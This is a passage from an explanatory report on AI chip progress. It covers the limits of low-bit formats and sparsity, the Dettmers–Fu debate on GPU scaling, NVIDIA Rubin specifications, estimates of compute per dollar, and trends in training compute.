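Skipping zeros may still offer some gains. The 2023 slides list two ways to go further: keeping fewer than two weights in every four, and skipping zeros in the data passing through the network as well as in the weights. Keeping one weight in four would double the peak speed again, if networks still worked with so few. Dally spent years trying to exploit zeros wherever they fell, without a fixed pattern, but keeping track of irregular zeros added too much overhead, and he said that many of these attempts turned out to be bad ideas.

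### How many halvings are left below 4 bits?

Smaller number formats gave the largest gain, and they have the clearest limit. NVIDIA has halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 16, 8 and 4. Two more halvings would bring it to a single bit. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. If each halving doubled the speed, the resulting fourfold speedup would equal less than three years of growth at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

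Even those two halvings would save less than the earlier ones. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale factor. If each group of 16 numbers still needed an 8-bit scale factor, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut memory use threefold instead of fourfold. Multiplication would take fewer resources, but a chip also has to add up the results, and those sums need more bits than the inputs.

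Dally said that number formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits." He said even one bit isn't a strict limit, because arithmetic coding (a compression method) can store common values in less than one bit on average. That would save memory and bandwidth, but a chip would still have to unpack the numbers before calculating with them.

Another idea is to store the logarithm of each number. In a 4-bit format, the largest rounding error would be 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating-point numbers and 33 percent for whole numbers. Multiplication would also become addition. Adding the results becomes harder, though the chip can put off most of that work until the end of a long sum. This would make better use of 4 bits, but it would not halve the number of bits again. Dally accepts that the easy steps are over but still sees "room for a bunch of doublings".

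### Dettmers and Fu on whether GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, was much more pessimistic. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let language models run with fewer bits. He argued that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that makers have since added only features whose benefits run out quickly. He listed 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, the background copying unit, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers, and expected no meaningful improvement in GPUs beyond these. He thought better racks and data centres would still help, but perhaps only until 2026 or 2027.

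The argument behind the list is that as transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient faster than data movement does, because data still have to cross the chip. A designer could easily build a chip that could do ten times as much arithmetic, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough. Using fewer bits per number used to reduce both the arithmetic and the memory needed. Based on his own research into which number formats work best, Dettmers thinks this has ended and that any new format will reduce one only by increasing the other.

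The date in his claim is odd, because three of the six listed features (16-bit numbers, high-bandwidth memory and tensor cores) reached NVIDIA's data-centre chips in 2016 and 2017. That was before the supposed peak, so they can't be what came after it. The claim that each feature gives a gain only once is much stronger, and it agrees with Dally's breakdown.

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's summary of the reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Fu argued that large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and that running the finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Better software could therefore get much more out of existing chips, and training with 4-bit numbers would add to this gain. Fu also pointed out that the models of the time had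 been trained on older hardware, so the effects of the newest chips had yet to appear. When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data, and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

There is good evidence that software can matter this much. NVIDIA made its A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training tests without changing the chip. Dally reports that six months of tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Part of that gain reflects a low starting point, because NVIDIA submitted the first H100 results within about a week of getting the chip.

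But utilisation has a limit too. Raising it from 20 percent to the H100's usual maximum of 80 to 85 percent would give a one-time gain of about fourfold, which communication between chips would partly reduce.

The low figure for running models is hard to raise because memory speed limits it. To produce the next piece of text for one user, a chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte, so a chip that reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second can do about 38 trillion operations per second. If its peak is 17,500 trillion, it runs at 0.2 percent of that peak even with perfect software. Operators raise the figure by serving many users at once, so that each weight read from memory is used for all of them, but each user then gets text more slowly. Much of the unused speed in Fu's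 example is therefore due to the memory limit that Dettmers describes.

### What the chips of 2026 show

The 19.2 trillion bytes and 17,500 trillion operations per second are the specifications of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, a month after Dettmers wrote that the last significant generation of GPUs had already come. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that Rubin was five times as fast as Blackwell at running models, with 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second against 10,000. This comparison has the same fault as Huang's law, because NVIDIA marks the 50,000 as relying on skipped zeros, while Blackwell's 10,000 doesn't. Without skipping zeros, Rubin reaches 35,000, which is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell.

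The table compares Rubin with two earlier chips, using speeds that exclude any gain from skipping zeros. The B300's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, which is the usual ratio.

| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | 989 | about 2,250 | 4,000 | 4.0 times |
| 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | 2,000 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 8.8 times |
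| 4-bit speed (trillion per second) | none | 14,000 | 35,000 | |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | about 8 | 19.2 | 5.7 times |
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | about 208 | 336 | 4.2 times |
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

Dettmers is largely right for 16-bit computation. Speed has doubled about every two years since the H100, while the long-run trend of doubling every 1.43 years would have given a sevenfold gain by now. Transistor counts rose slightly more than speed, so each transistor does no more 16-bit work than it did in 2022. Half of the gain came from adding a second die, as the number of transistors per die has only doubled in four years.

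At 8 bits, by contrast, speed grew 72 percent a year, faster than the long-run trend for 16 bits. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas older chips were only twice as fast. NVIDIA probably achieved this by giving more of the chip to short formats, since an 8-bit multiplier needs only about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. If so, this was another one-off gain, a large one that isn't on Dettmers's list.

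Memory also improved more than Dettmers's argument suggests. Bandwidth used to double every 3.4 years but has doubled about every 1.6 years since the H100. Rubin uses HBM4, a new generation of stacked memory with a connection to the processor twice as wide as before. NVIDIA gives a maximum bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's, though its specifications table lists 19.2 trillion. At 16 bits, Rubin needs only about 210 operations per byte to stay busy, fewer than the H100's 295. At 8 bits it needs about 910, compared with roughly 600 for the H100. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but latency, the delay before data arrive, "has not improved at all".

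Rubin's gain over the H100 is smaller per watt than in peak speed. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined speed of 160 exaflop/s at 16 bits and 700 at 8 bits. The same site could hold about 71,000 H100s, assuming it draws twice the chips' rated power, as data centres typically do. They would provide 70 exaflop/s at 16 bits and about 140 at 8. Computation per watt has therefore risen about 2.3-fold in four years at 16 bits and fivefold at 8. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because NVIDIA reaches 40,000 GPUs by running them at lower-power settings but still counts their full peak speed.

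Dettmers was wrong, at least about speed, that no significant generation would follow Blackwell. His claim, however, was about performance per cost, which also depends on what NVIDIA charges. He was right that the gains come increasingly from changes that can only go so far, such as using fewer bits per number. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the first Blackwell chips for developers who already train in 4 bits, but about 1.6 times as fast for those who still need 16 bits, in line with its extra transistors.

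Fu thinks a chip like Rubin makes the software problem both harder and more rewarding to solve. When tensor cores get faster, the remaining steps take up a larger share of the time, as Amdahl's law predicts. One such step is softmax, which turns a model's comparisons between pieces of text into weights that add up to one. Softmax needs exponential functions, which tensor cores can't calculate. NVIDIA therefore made Rubin's 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as Blackwell's per clock cycle, and let some steps start before the previous one has finished.

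NVIDIA, which sells both chips, projects that Rubin will train a very large model in the same time as Blackwell with a quarter as many GPUs. If both chips train at 4 bits, this also requires slightly better utilisation, because peak 4-bit speed rose only 3.5-fold. Fu's figures leave open a fourfold gain from software, which would equal four years of hardware progress at the rate at which 16-bit speed has grown since 2022.

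## How fast is the price of computation falling?

The price of a given amount of computing speed fell by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025, so a dollar bought about 49 percent more each year. Studies of earlier chips found slower progress, partly because they measured it differently. Most of the recent gain came in a single year, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and progress had nearly stopped by the end of 2025. GPU prices then rose in 2026, so buyers of the same chips got less for their money.

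### Estimates since 2017

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made two early estimates for GPUs. In 2017 it found that the price of 32-bit computing speed was falling about tenfold every 10 to 16 years, so speed per dollar doubled every three to five years. In 2019 Asya Bergal of AI Impacts found that speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit instructions that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI doubts the last figure because it rests on only nine data points.

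Epoch AI's own, much larger study in 2022 covered 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, and 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in the month they appeared. Epoch AI considered about 2.5 years the best description and anything below 2 years implausible.

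In a 2023 follow-up, Epoch AI estimated the doubling time for machine-learning GPUs at 2.1 years. The study's data included 47 chips common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023, according to a summary on the website of ALLPCB, a circuit-board maker.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT divided the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs by their release prices. Prices rose 14.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, so speed per dollar grew only 41 percent a year, although 16-bit speed grew 62 percent. The price of each year's best chip rose faster, by 22.7 percent a year. Memory capacity per dollar grew only 9 percent a year, and memory bandwidth per dollar grew 8 percent.

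In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on what companies actually bought. It covers 24 chip models, including Google's and Amazon's, and adds up all sales in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025:

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold / total amount spent on them

This average grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 36 to 66 percent.

| Study | Chips | Speed measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
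|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs | 32-bit | 15 to 26% | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | 32-bit | 17% | 4.4 years |
| | | 16-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| | | 16-bit, multiply-and-add | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| | 26 used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| | 57 best for the money | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
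| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| | | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 models weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The number format can greatly change the estimate. From the same NVIDIA chips and prices, Del Sozzo and colleagues get 31 percent a year at 32 bits, 41 percent at 16 bits, and 50 percent at 16 bits if they also count the multiplications by zero that newer chips skip. Epoch AI's 2022 study, also at 32 bits, found a similar 33 percent with a very different set of chips.

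The 2026 estimate tries to avoid the problem by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 2,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers scores 16,000 trillion either way. Halving the bits therefore raises the score only if the speed more than doubles.

The estimated rate also depends on which GPUs are counted. GPUs that AI researchers use have improved faster than GPUs in general, but Epoch AI suspects this is partly because laboratories have spent more on top GPUs over time.

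Weighting by sales has a similar effect, and it also stops rarely sold chips from distorting the trend. A fit through product launches counts every model equally, whereas in the second quarter of 2024 the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 70 percent of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. The weighted average also includes chips that companies bought for reasons other than value. In early 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion in one quarter on the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. It gave a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. H20 sales had ended by the last quarter of the year, which raised average performance per dollar even though no chip had improved.

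Estimates also depend on which price they use. Older studies mostly rely on release prices. Epoch AI's hardware database takes some of these from news coverage and price archives, because manufacturers don't always publish them. The 2026 estimate instead uses reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a 13 percent fall that a study based on release prices would miss. But it assumes a constant price for every other chip, so it misses any later discounts or increases for those chips.

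Adjusting for inflation changes these figures only slightly. The 49 percent figure is in constant 2025 dollars, and without the adjustment it would be 45 percent. US inflation averaged about 2.5 percent a year over the period Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, so adjusting their prices would raise their 16-bit figure from 41 to about 44 percent.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, which show what else buyers could have bought with their money. It explains that its team debated at length which prices to use, since no index covers the price of AI goods and services.

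Because of these differences, the rise from 33 percent in the 2022 study to 49 percent in the 2026 study is weak evidence that progress has sped up. For machine-learning chips, the 2022 study's 95 percent range of 1.54 to 3.13 years overlaps with the 2026 study's 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

### Most of the recent gain came from one generation of chips

Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures for each type of chip and are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

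| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 (Q2) | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 1.29 | 20% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 1.60 | 47% |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 1.96 | 60% |
| Autumn 2025 (Q3) | 2.27 | 72% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 2.32 | 79% |

A chip's performance per dollar barely changes while it is on sale. Average performance per dollar rises mainly when a better chip comes out, and it keeps rising until most buyers have switched. By the end of 2025 that switch was almost complete, and the average grew only about 2 percent in the last quarter.

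The gain from each chip generation varies a lot. At late-2023 prices, the H100 gave only 26 percent more performance per dollar than the A100, NVIDIA's previous top chip, which is why the average barely moved while the H100 dominated sales. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip sold in 72-GPU racks, gave 91 percent more than the H100 did at the end of 2024. The 49 percent growth rate comes from fitting a straight line through a flat period and a steep one. Its statistical range doesn't include the risk that the next generation arrives late or costs too much.

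Part of the gain also came from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, which followed the GB200 in 2025, scores 32 percent higher per dollar when speed is multiplied by the number of bits. But its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so its score is 50 percent higher at 4 bits than at 8. At 8 bits, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 and costs more, so it gives about 12 percent less speed per dollar, although it has more memory. If the GB300 is rated at its 8-bit speed, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 falls from 49 to about 40 percent a year.

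A longer comparison also shows performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years. But about a sixfold gain came from the introduction of tensor cores, which can happen only once. Without that gain, the rate would have been about 22 percent a year.

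These figures contradict, at least for peak speed, Tim Dettmers's claim that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. The A100 came out in 2020, and a GB300 bought in late 2025 gave about 2.4 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an A100 bought in late 2023. That is slow progress for chips released five years apart, and the small improvement from the A100 to the H100 shows why someone might have thought progress had ended.

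### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.38 times as much, and NVIDIA's GB300 gives 2.33 times as much. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they use different kinds of price. Google and Amazon designed their chips for their own data centres and did not sell them, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay to have the chips made, including the manufacturing partner's margin. NVIDIA's prices also include NVIDIA's own high margin.

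If Google sold the TPU v6e at a 60 percent margin, only 40 cents of each dollar the buyer paid would cover the cost of the chip. The TPU's figure of 5.88 would then fall to 2.35, almost the same as the GB300's. Companies that rent TPUs through Google's cloud also pay Google a margin, which the estimate leaves out.

The low prices distort the comparison between chips more than they distort the average. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out would lower that quarter's average from 2.32 to 2.18. Earlier TPUs, priced in the same way, also raised the averages for 2023, so the effect on the growth rate is probably small.

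More recent tests suggest that some of the advantage is real. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ran a language model with 397 billion weights on the newer TPUv7 and on NVIDIA's B200 and B300, all with 8-bit numbers. The TPU did up to 50 percent more work per dollar. Google now sells TPUs to other companies, and *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers.

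Amazon's Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in a test with AI agents, but the GB300 started answering sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). Both results are best cases, each from a particular model and set of requests.

### What a dollar buys in practice

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to how chips perform in training but a much worse one when they run models, where memory and the links between chips often limit speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduces the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both limits in estimating how much work a chip can do.

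Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this index, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Epoch AI's price data imply that a GB300 costs about $42,000, or 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. The gain per dollar is therefore about 1.5 times for 8-bit speed and 15 times for agent work.

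| Measure | GB300 compared with H100, per chip | Per dollar spent on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Peak operations × bits | 3.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Inference Performance Index, agent work | 25 times | 15 times |

The last row depends on a model of how agents use chips, and none of the rows include the cost of the rack and its network. But the large gain has a good explanation. Each step of an agent's work builds on all the text so far. The chip keeps intermediate results for each conversation in memory so that it doesn't have to process that text again. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can fill the fast memory, so operators have to move some of these results to slower storage or to other chips.

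The extra memory lets the chips serve more users at once, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits. Two servers with a total of sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 536 for conversations, or about 34 per chip. A rack of 72 chips with 270 gigabytes each has 19,440 gigabytes. Loading the same model once leaves about 260 gigabytes per chip, nearly eight times as much. The rack's fast links also join all 72 chips instead of eight.

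The rack a chip is installed in can affect its performance as much as the chip's own design. By Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack does about 1.9 times as much agent work as a B300 in a group of eight, though the two have the same kind of processor. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by the venture-capital firm Wing, describes tests in which the gap was larger. A B200 running the DeepSeek R1 model produced 941 tokens (short pieces of text) per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

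The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The difference came from better chips and racks, which let each unit of raw computing power do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. This extra gain probably can't continue for long, and Li expects growth to slow. One GB300 counts as 25 H100s, so the newer racks will soon make up most of the total capacity, and switching away from older chips will then add little.

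Software can lower the cost of computation even when the hardware stays the same. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X ran one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. This nineteenfold speedup cost the chip's owner nothing. In February, the chip was running at only about 5 percent of the speed it could reach.

Storage can help too. In an eight-hour test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the companies WEKA and Nebius ran coding agents on a server with eight B300s. Without extra storage, 60 percent of the work of reading input went to text the system had already processed. Adding shared flash storage to keep earlier results raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold.

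The cost per token varies even on a single machine, depending on how many requests it handles at once. In November 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests of AI hardware, published results for a 72-chip rack of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the rack produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or about 32 per user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With only five requests, a system of the same type produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per user. If both systems cost the same to run, each token costs 61 times as much with five requests as with 1,536.

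Buyers should therefore be careful with a manufacturer's best figure. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements, in which agent work cost up to 35 times less per token on Rubin racks than on GB300 racks. Rubin's memory bandwidth is at most about 2.8 times the B300's, and its peak 8-bit speed is about four times as high, so much of the cost difference must come from other parts of the system, from software or from the conditions NVIDIA chose to compare.

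### Did prices stop falling in 2026?

In November 2026, Engadget reported that GPU purchase prices had risen steeply during a shortage of memory chips. This reverses the usual trend for someone buying the same chip as before. If a chip's price rises 25 percent, it gives 20 percent less computing speed per dollar.

The hourly price of renting a GPU depends on demand as well as on the cost of the chip. A $42,000 GB300 that runs for five years costs its owner about 96 cents an hour, before electricity, the rest of the server and the building. The owner can charge much more if customers are competing for chips. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In that case, hourly rates for existing chips can rise even as the chips get older.

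Renters don't always save money by choosing the newest chip. Nexithon Technologies cites guidance from Amazon's cloud service that compares several NVIDIA GPUs with a small one, the L4. The H200 does 3.8 times as much work as the L4 at 3.5 times the cost, or 9 percent more work per dollar. The slower L40S does 2.5 times as much work at 1.7 times the cost, or 47 percent more per dollar. The H200's extra speed and memory are useful mainly to renters whose models are too large for the cheaper chip or run too slowly on it.

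It is less clear whether the average computation per dollar across all purchases also fell in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives growth of 49 percent a year, but the data behind that figure end in 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. By the end of 2025, the average had almost stopped rising and 79 percent of spending went to Blackwell chips, so higher prices for those chips would have lowered the average.

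Two changes could have pushed it up again. The first is a shift towards cheaper designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The second is Rubin, which was running benchmarks by August.

NVIDIA's Rubin is about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300, measured in operations times bits, so it gives more speed per dollar only if it costs less than about $98,000. For developers who need 16-bit numbers, the limit is about $67,000, because Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast at that precision. For average speed per dollar to rise another 49 percent in a year, Rubin would have to cost no more than about $66,000, even if every buyer switched to it at once.

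## Has AI computing power grown through better chips or through more spending?

AI computing power has grown through both, but more through spending. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, companies' quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. In the last year of that period, though, better chips contributed slightly more than extra spending. The largest training runs also grew because developers let them run for longer, but they can't keep lengthening them.

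### Dollars times performance per dollar

The computing power that companies buy in any period is the product of two factors:

computing power bought = spending × price-performance

Both spending and performance per dollar grew in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $38.5 billion, in 2025 dollars. The average dollar bought 1.29 times as much performance, measured in operations times bits, as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Buyers got the performance of 1.9 million H100s. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $60.1 billion at an average of 2.32, which bought the performance of about 5.4 million H100s. Spending had risen 1.56-fold and performance per dollar 1.81-fold, so the computing power bought per quarter rose 2.8-fold (1.56 × 1.81).

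Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of total growth. Spending's share for that year is ln 1.56 / ln 2.82, or 43 percent. Its share is quite different in other periods.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 15.9 times | 2.5 times | 40 times | 75% |
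| Q4 2023 to Q4 2025 | 3.9 times | 2.6 times | 10 times | 59% |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 43% |

Spending quadrupled within 2023 while performance per dollar fell slightly, so higher spending accounts for all of that year's growth in computing power. Better chips contributed more than spending only when buyers switched to Blackwell. Spending rises fairly steadily, whereas performance per dollar jumps with each new generation of chips, so either one can look like the main driver over a short period.

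The result for 2025 also depends on counting the GB300's 4-bit speed. If only its 8-bit speed counts, performance per dollar rose about 1.5-fold that year and computing power 2.3-fold, which makes spending's share 53 percent.

Epoch AI calculates spending by multiplying the number of chips sold by an assumed price for each. If a chip's true price was 10 percent higher than assumed, buyers spent more and got less computing power per dollar than calculated. These errors cancel when spending is multiplied by computing power per dollar, so wrong prices would change the split between the two factors but not the total growth in computing power. That growth is therefore more certain than the shares in the last column.

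### Faster chips cost more

Computing power also equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, and splitting growth this way makes better chips look far more important. The table applies this split to NVIDIA's sales, using unit counts and prices from Epoch AI's sales database. Speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

| NVIDIA's AI chips | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
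| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 times |
| Average speed (H100 = 1) | 0.78 | 2.30 | 2.9 times |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9 times |
| Average price | $21,700 | $38,300 | 1.8 times |
| Total spending | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.7 times |

NVIDIA sold slightly fewer chips but almost three times as much computing power. Measured by chip count, all the growth came from better chips. However, the average chip cost 77 percent more, so customers paid 71 percent more in total, and computing power per dollar rose only about 1.7-fold.

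The number of chips NVIDIA sold is a poor guide to how much it produced, for two reasons. First, a quarter of the chips in 2024 were H20s, the slow model for China, and NVIDIA sold almost none of these a year later. Excluding H20s, the number of chips rose 28 percent. Second, each Blackwell chip contains two dies. NVIDIA sold about 1.9 million dies in the third quarter of 2025, 80 percent more than a year before, so much of the increase in speed per chip came from using more silicon.

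### The largest AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They collected public data on about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each used AI chips, stood on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading machine at the time. They measured growth by fitting trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

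Peak 16-bit speed per machine grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90 percent range from 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips per machine and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. In January 2019 the machine with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 NVIDIA V100s. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, so its total speed was more than 50 times Summit's. According to Epoch AI, Colossus could repeat the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in under two hours.

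Spending accounts for 70 percent of the growth in computing power, even though the growth is split evenly between more chips and faster chips. Hardware cost per machine rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation while speed rose 2.5-fold, so speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year. The number of chips rose 1.6-fold a year, less than the cost, so the cost per chip must have risen about 19 percent a year.

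Speed per chip also grew faster in these machines than in AI chips generally, for which Pilz and colleagues cite a gain of 38 percent a year at 16-bit precision. They attribute the difference to the owners' choice of leading chips. Companies could afford more of these chips than public laboratories could, and the speed of leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold in the public sector.

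The data set probably covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, because many owners publish little about their machines, but it includes about half of the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. The trend is based on 57 machines, so adding a few very large missing ones could still change it.

### How training compute has grown

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the machines that perform it. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that this computation had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Later growth was slower than that estimate implied, partly because OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into generating those games, and Epoch AI treats the program as an outlier that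 makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of AI training compute into three eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, so researchers could keep up largely by buying better computers. Once neural networks with many layers began to succeed, the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015, a separate group of much larger models appeared, mostly from companies, and their training compute doubled about every ten months.

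Epoch AI later dropped the separate group and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at their release. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Growth may have slowed because early experiments used far less computing power than was available, so researchers could scale them up on existing GPUs, whereas runs above about 10²² FLOP needed a large dedicated cluster. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and both the size and the date of the slowdown depend on which models are included.

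Early language models used far less training compute than the largest game-playing and image models, but they caught up around 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold.

Cheaper computation explains only a small part of the growth in AI training compute. Human Progress, a website about long-term trends, reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the AI boom in 2012. If price-performance improved 35 percent a year, the same money bought about 27 times as much computation after the 11 years between the two models. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a fifth of the growth. Nearly all the rest came from developers paying for more chips and using them for longer.

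### Has the record fallen behind the trend?

In mid-2026, the highest estimate of training compute for an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September 2026 with 9.4 × 10²⁶. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research vice-president, said the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for Astra's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). That number of GPUs is consistent with the compute figure, since 100,000 Blackwell chips, each capable of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and running at 40 percent utilisation, would need about 109 days to do all of Astra's training.

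The new record is lower than expected from earlier growth. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Projecting growth of four- to fivefold a year from there matches the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in 2023 fairly well. The same growth rate gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted at 4 times a year | Predicted at 5 times a year |
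|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | starting point | starting point |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
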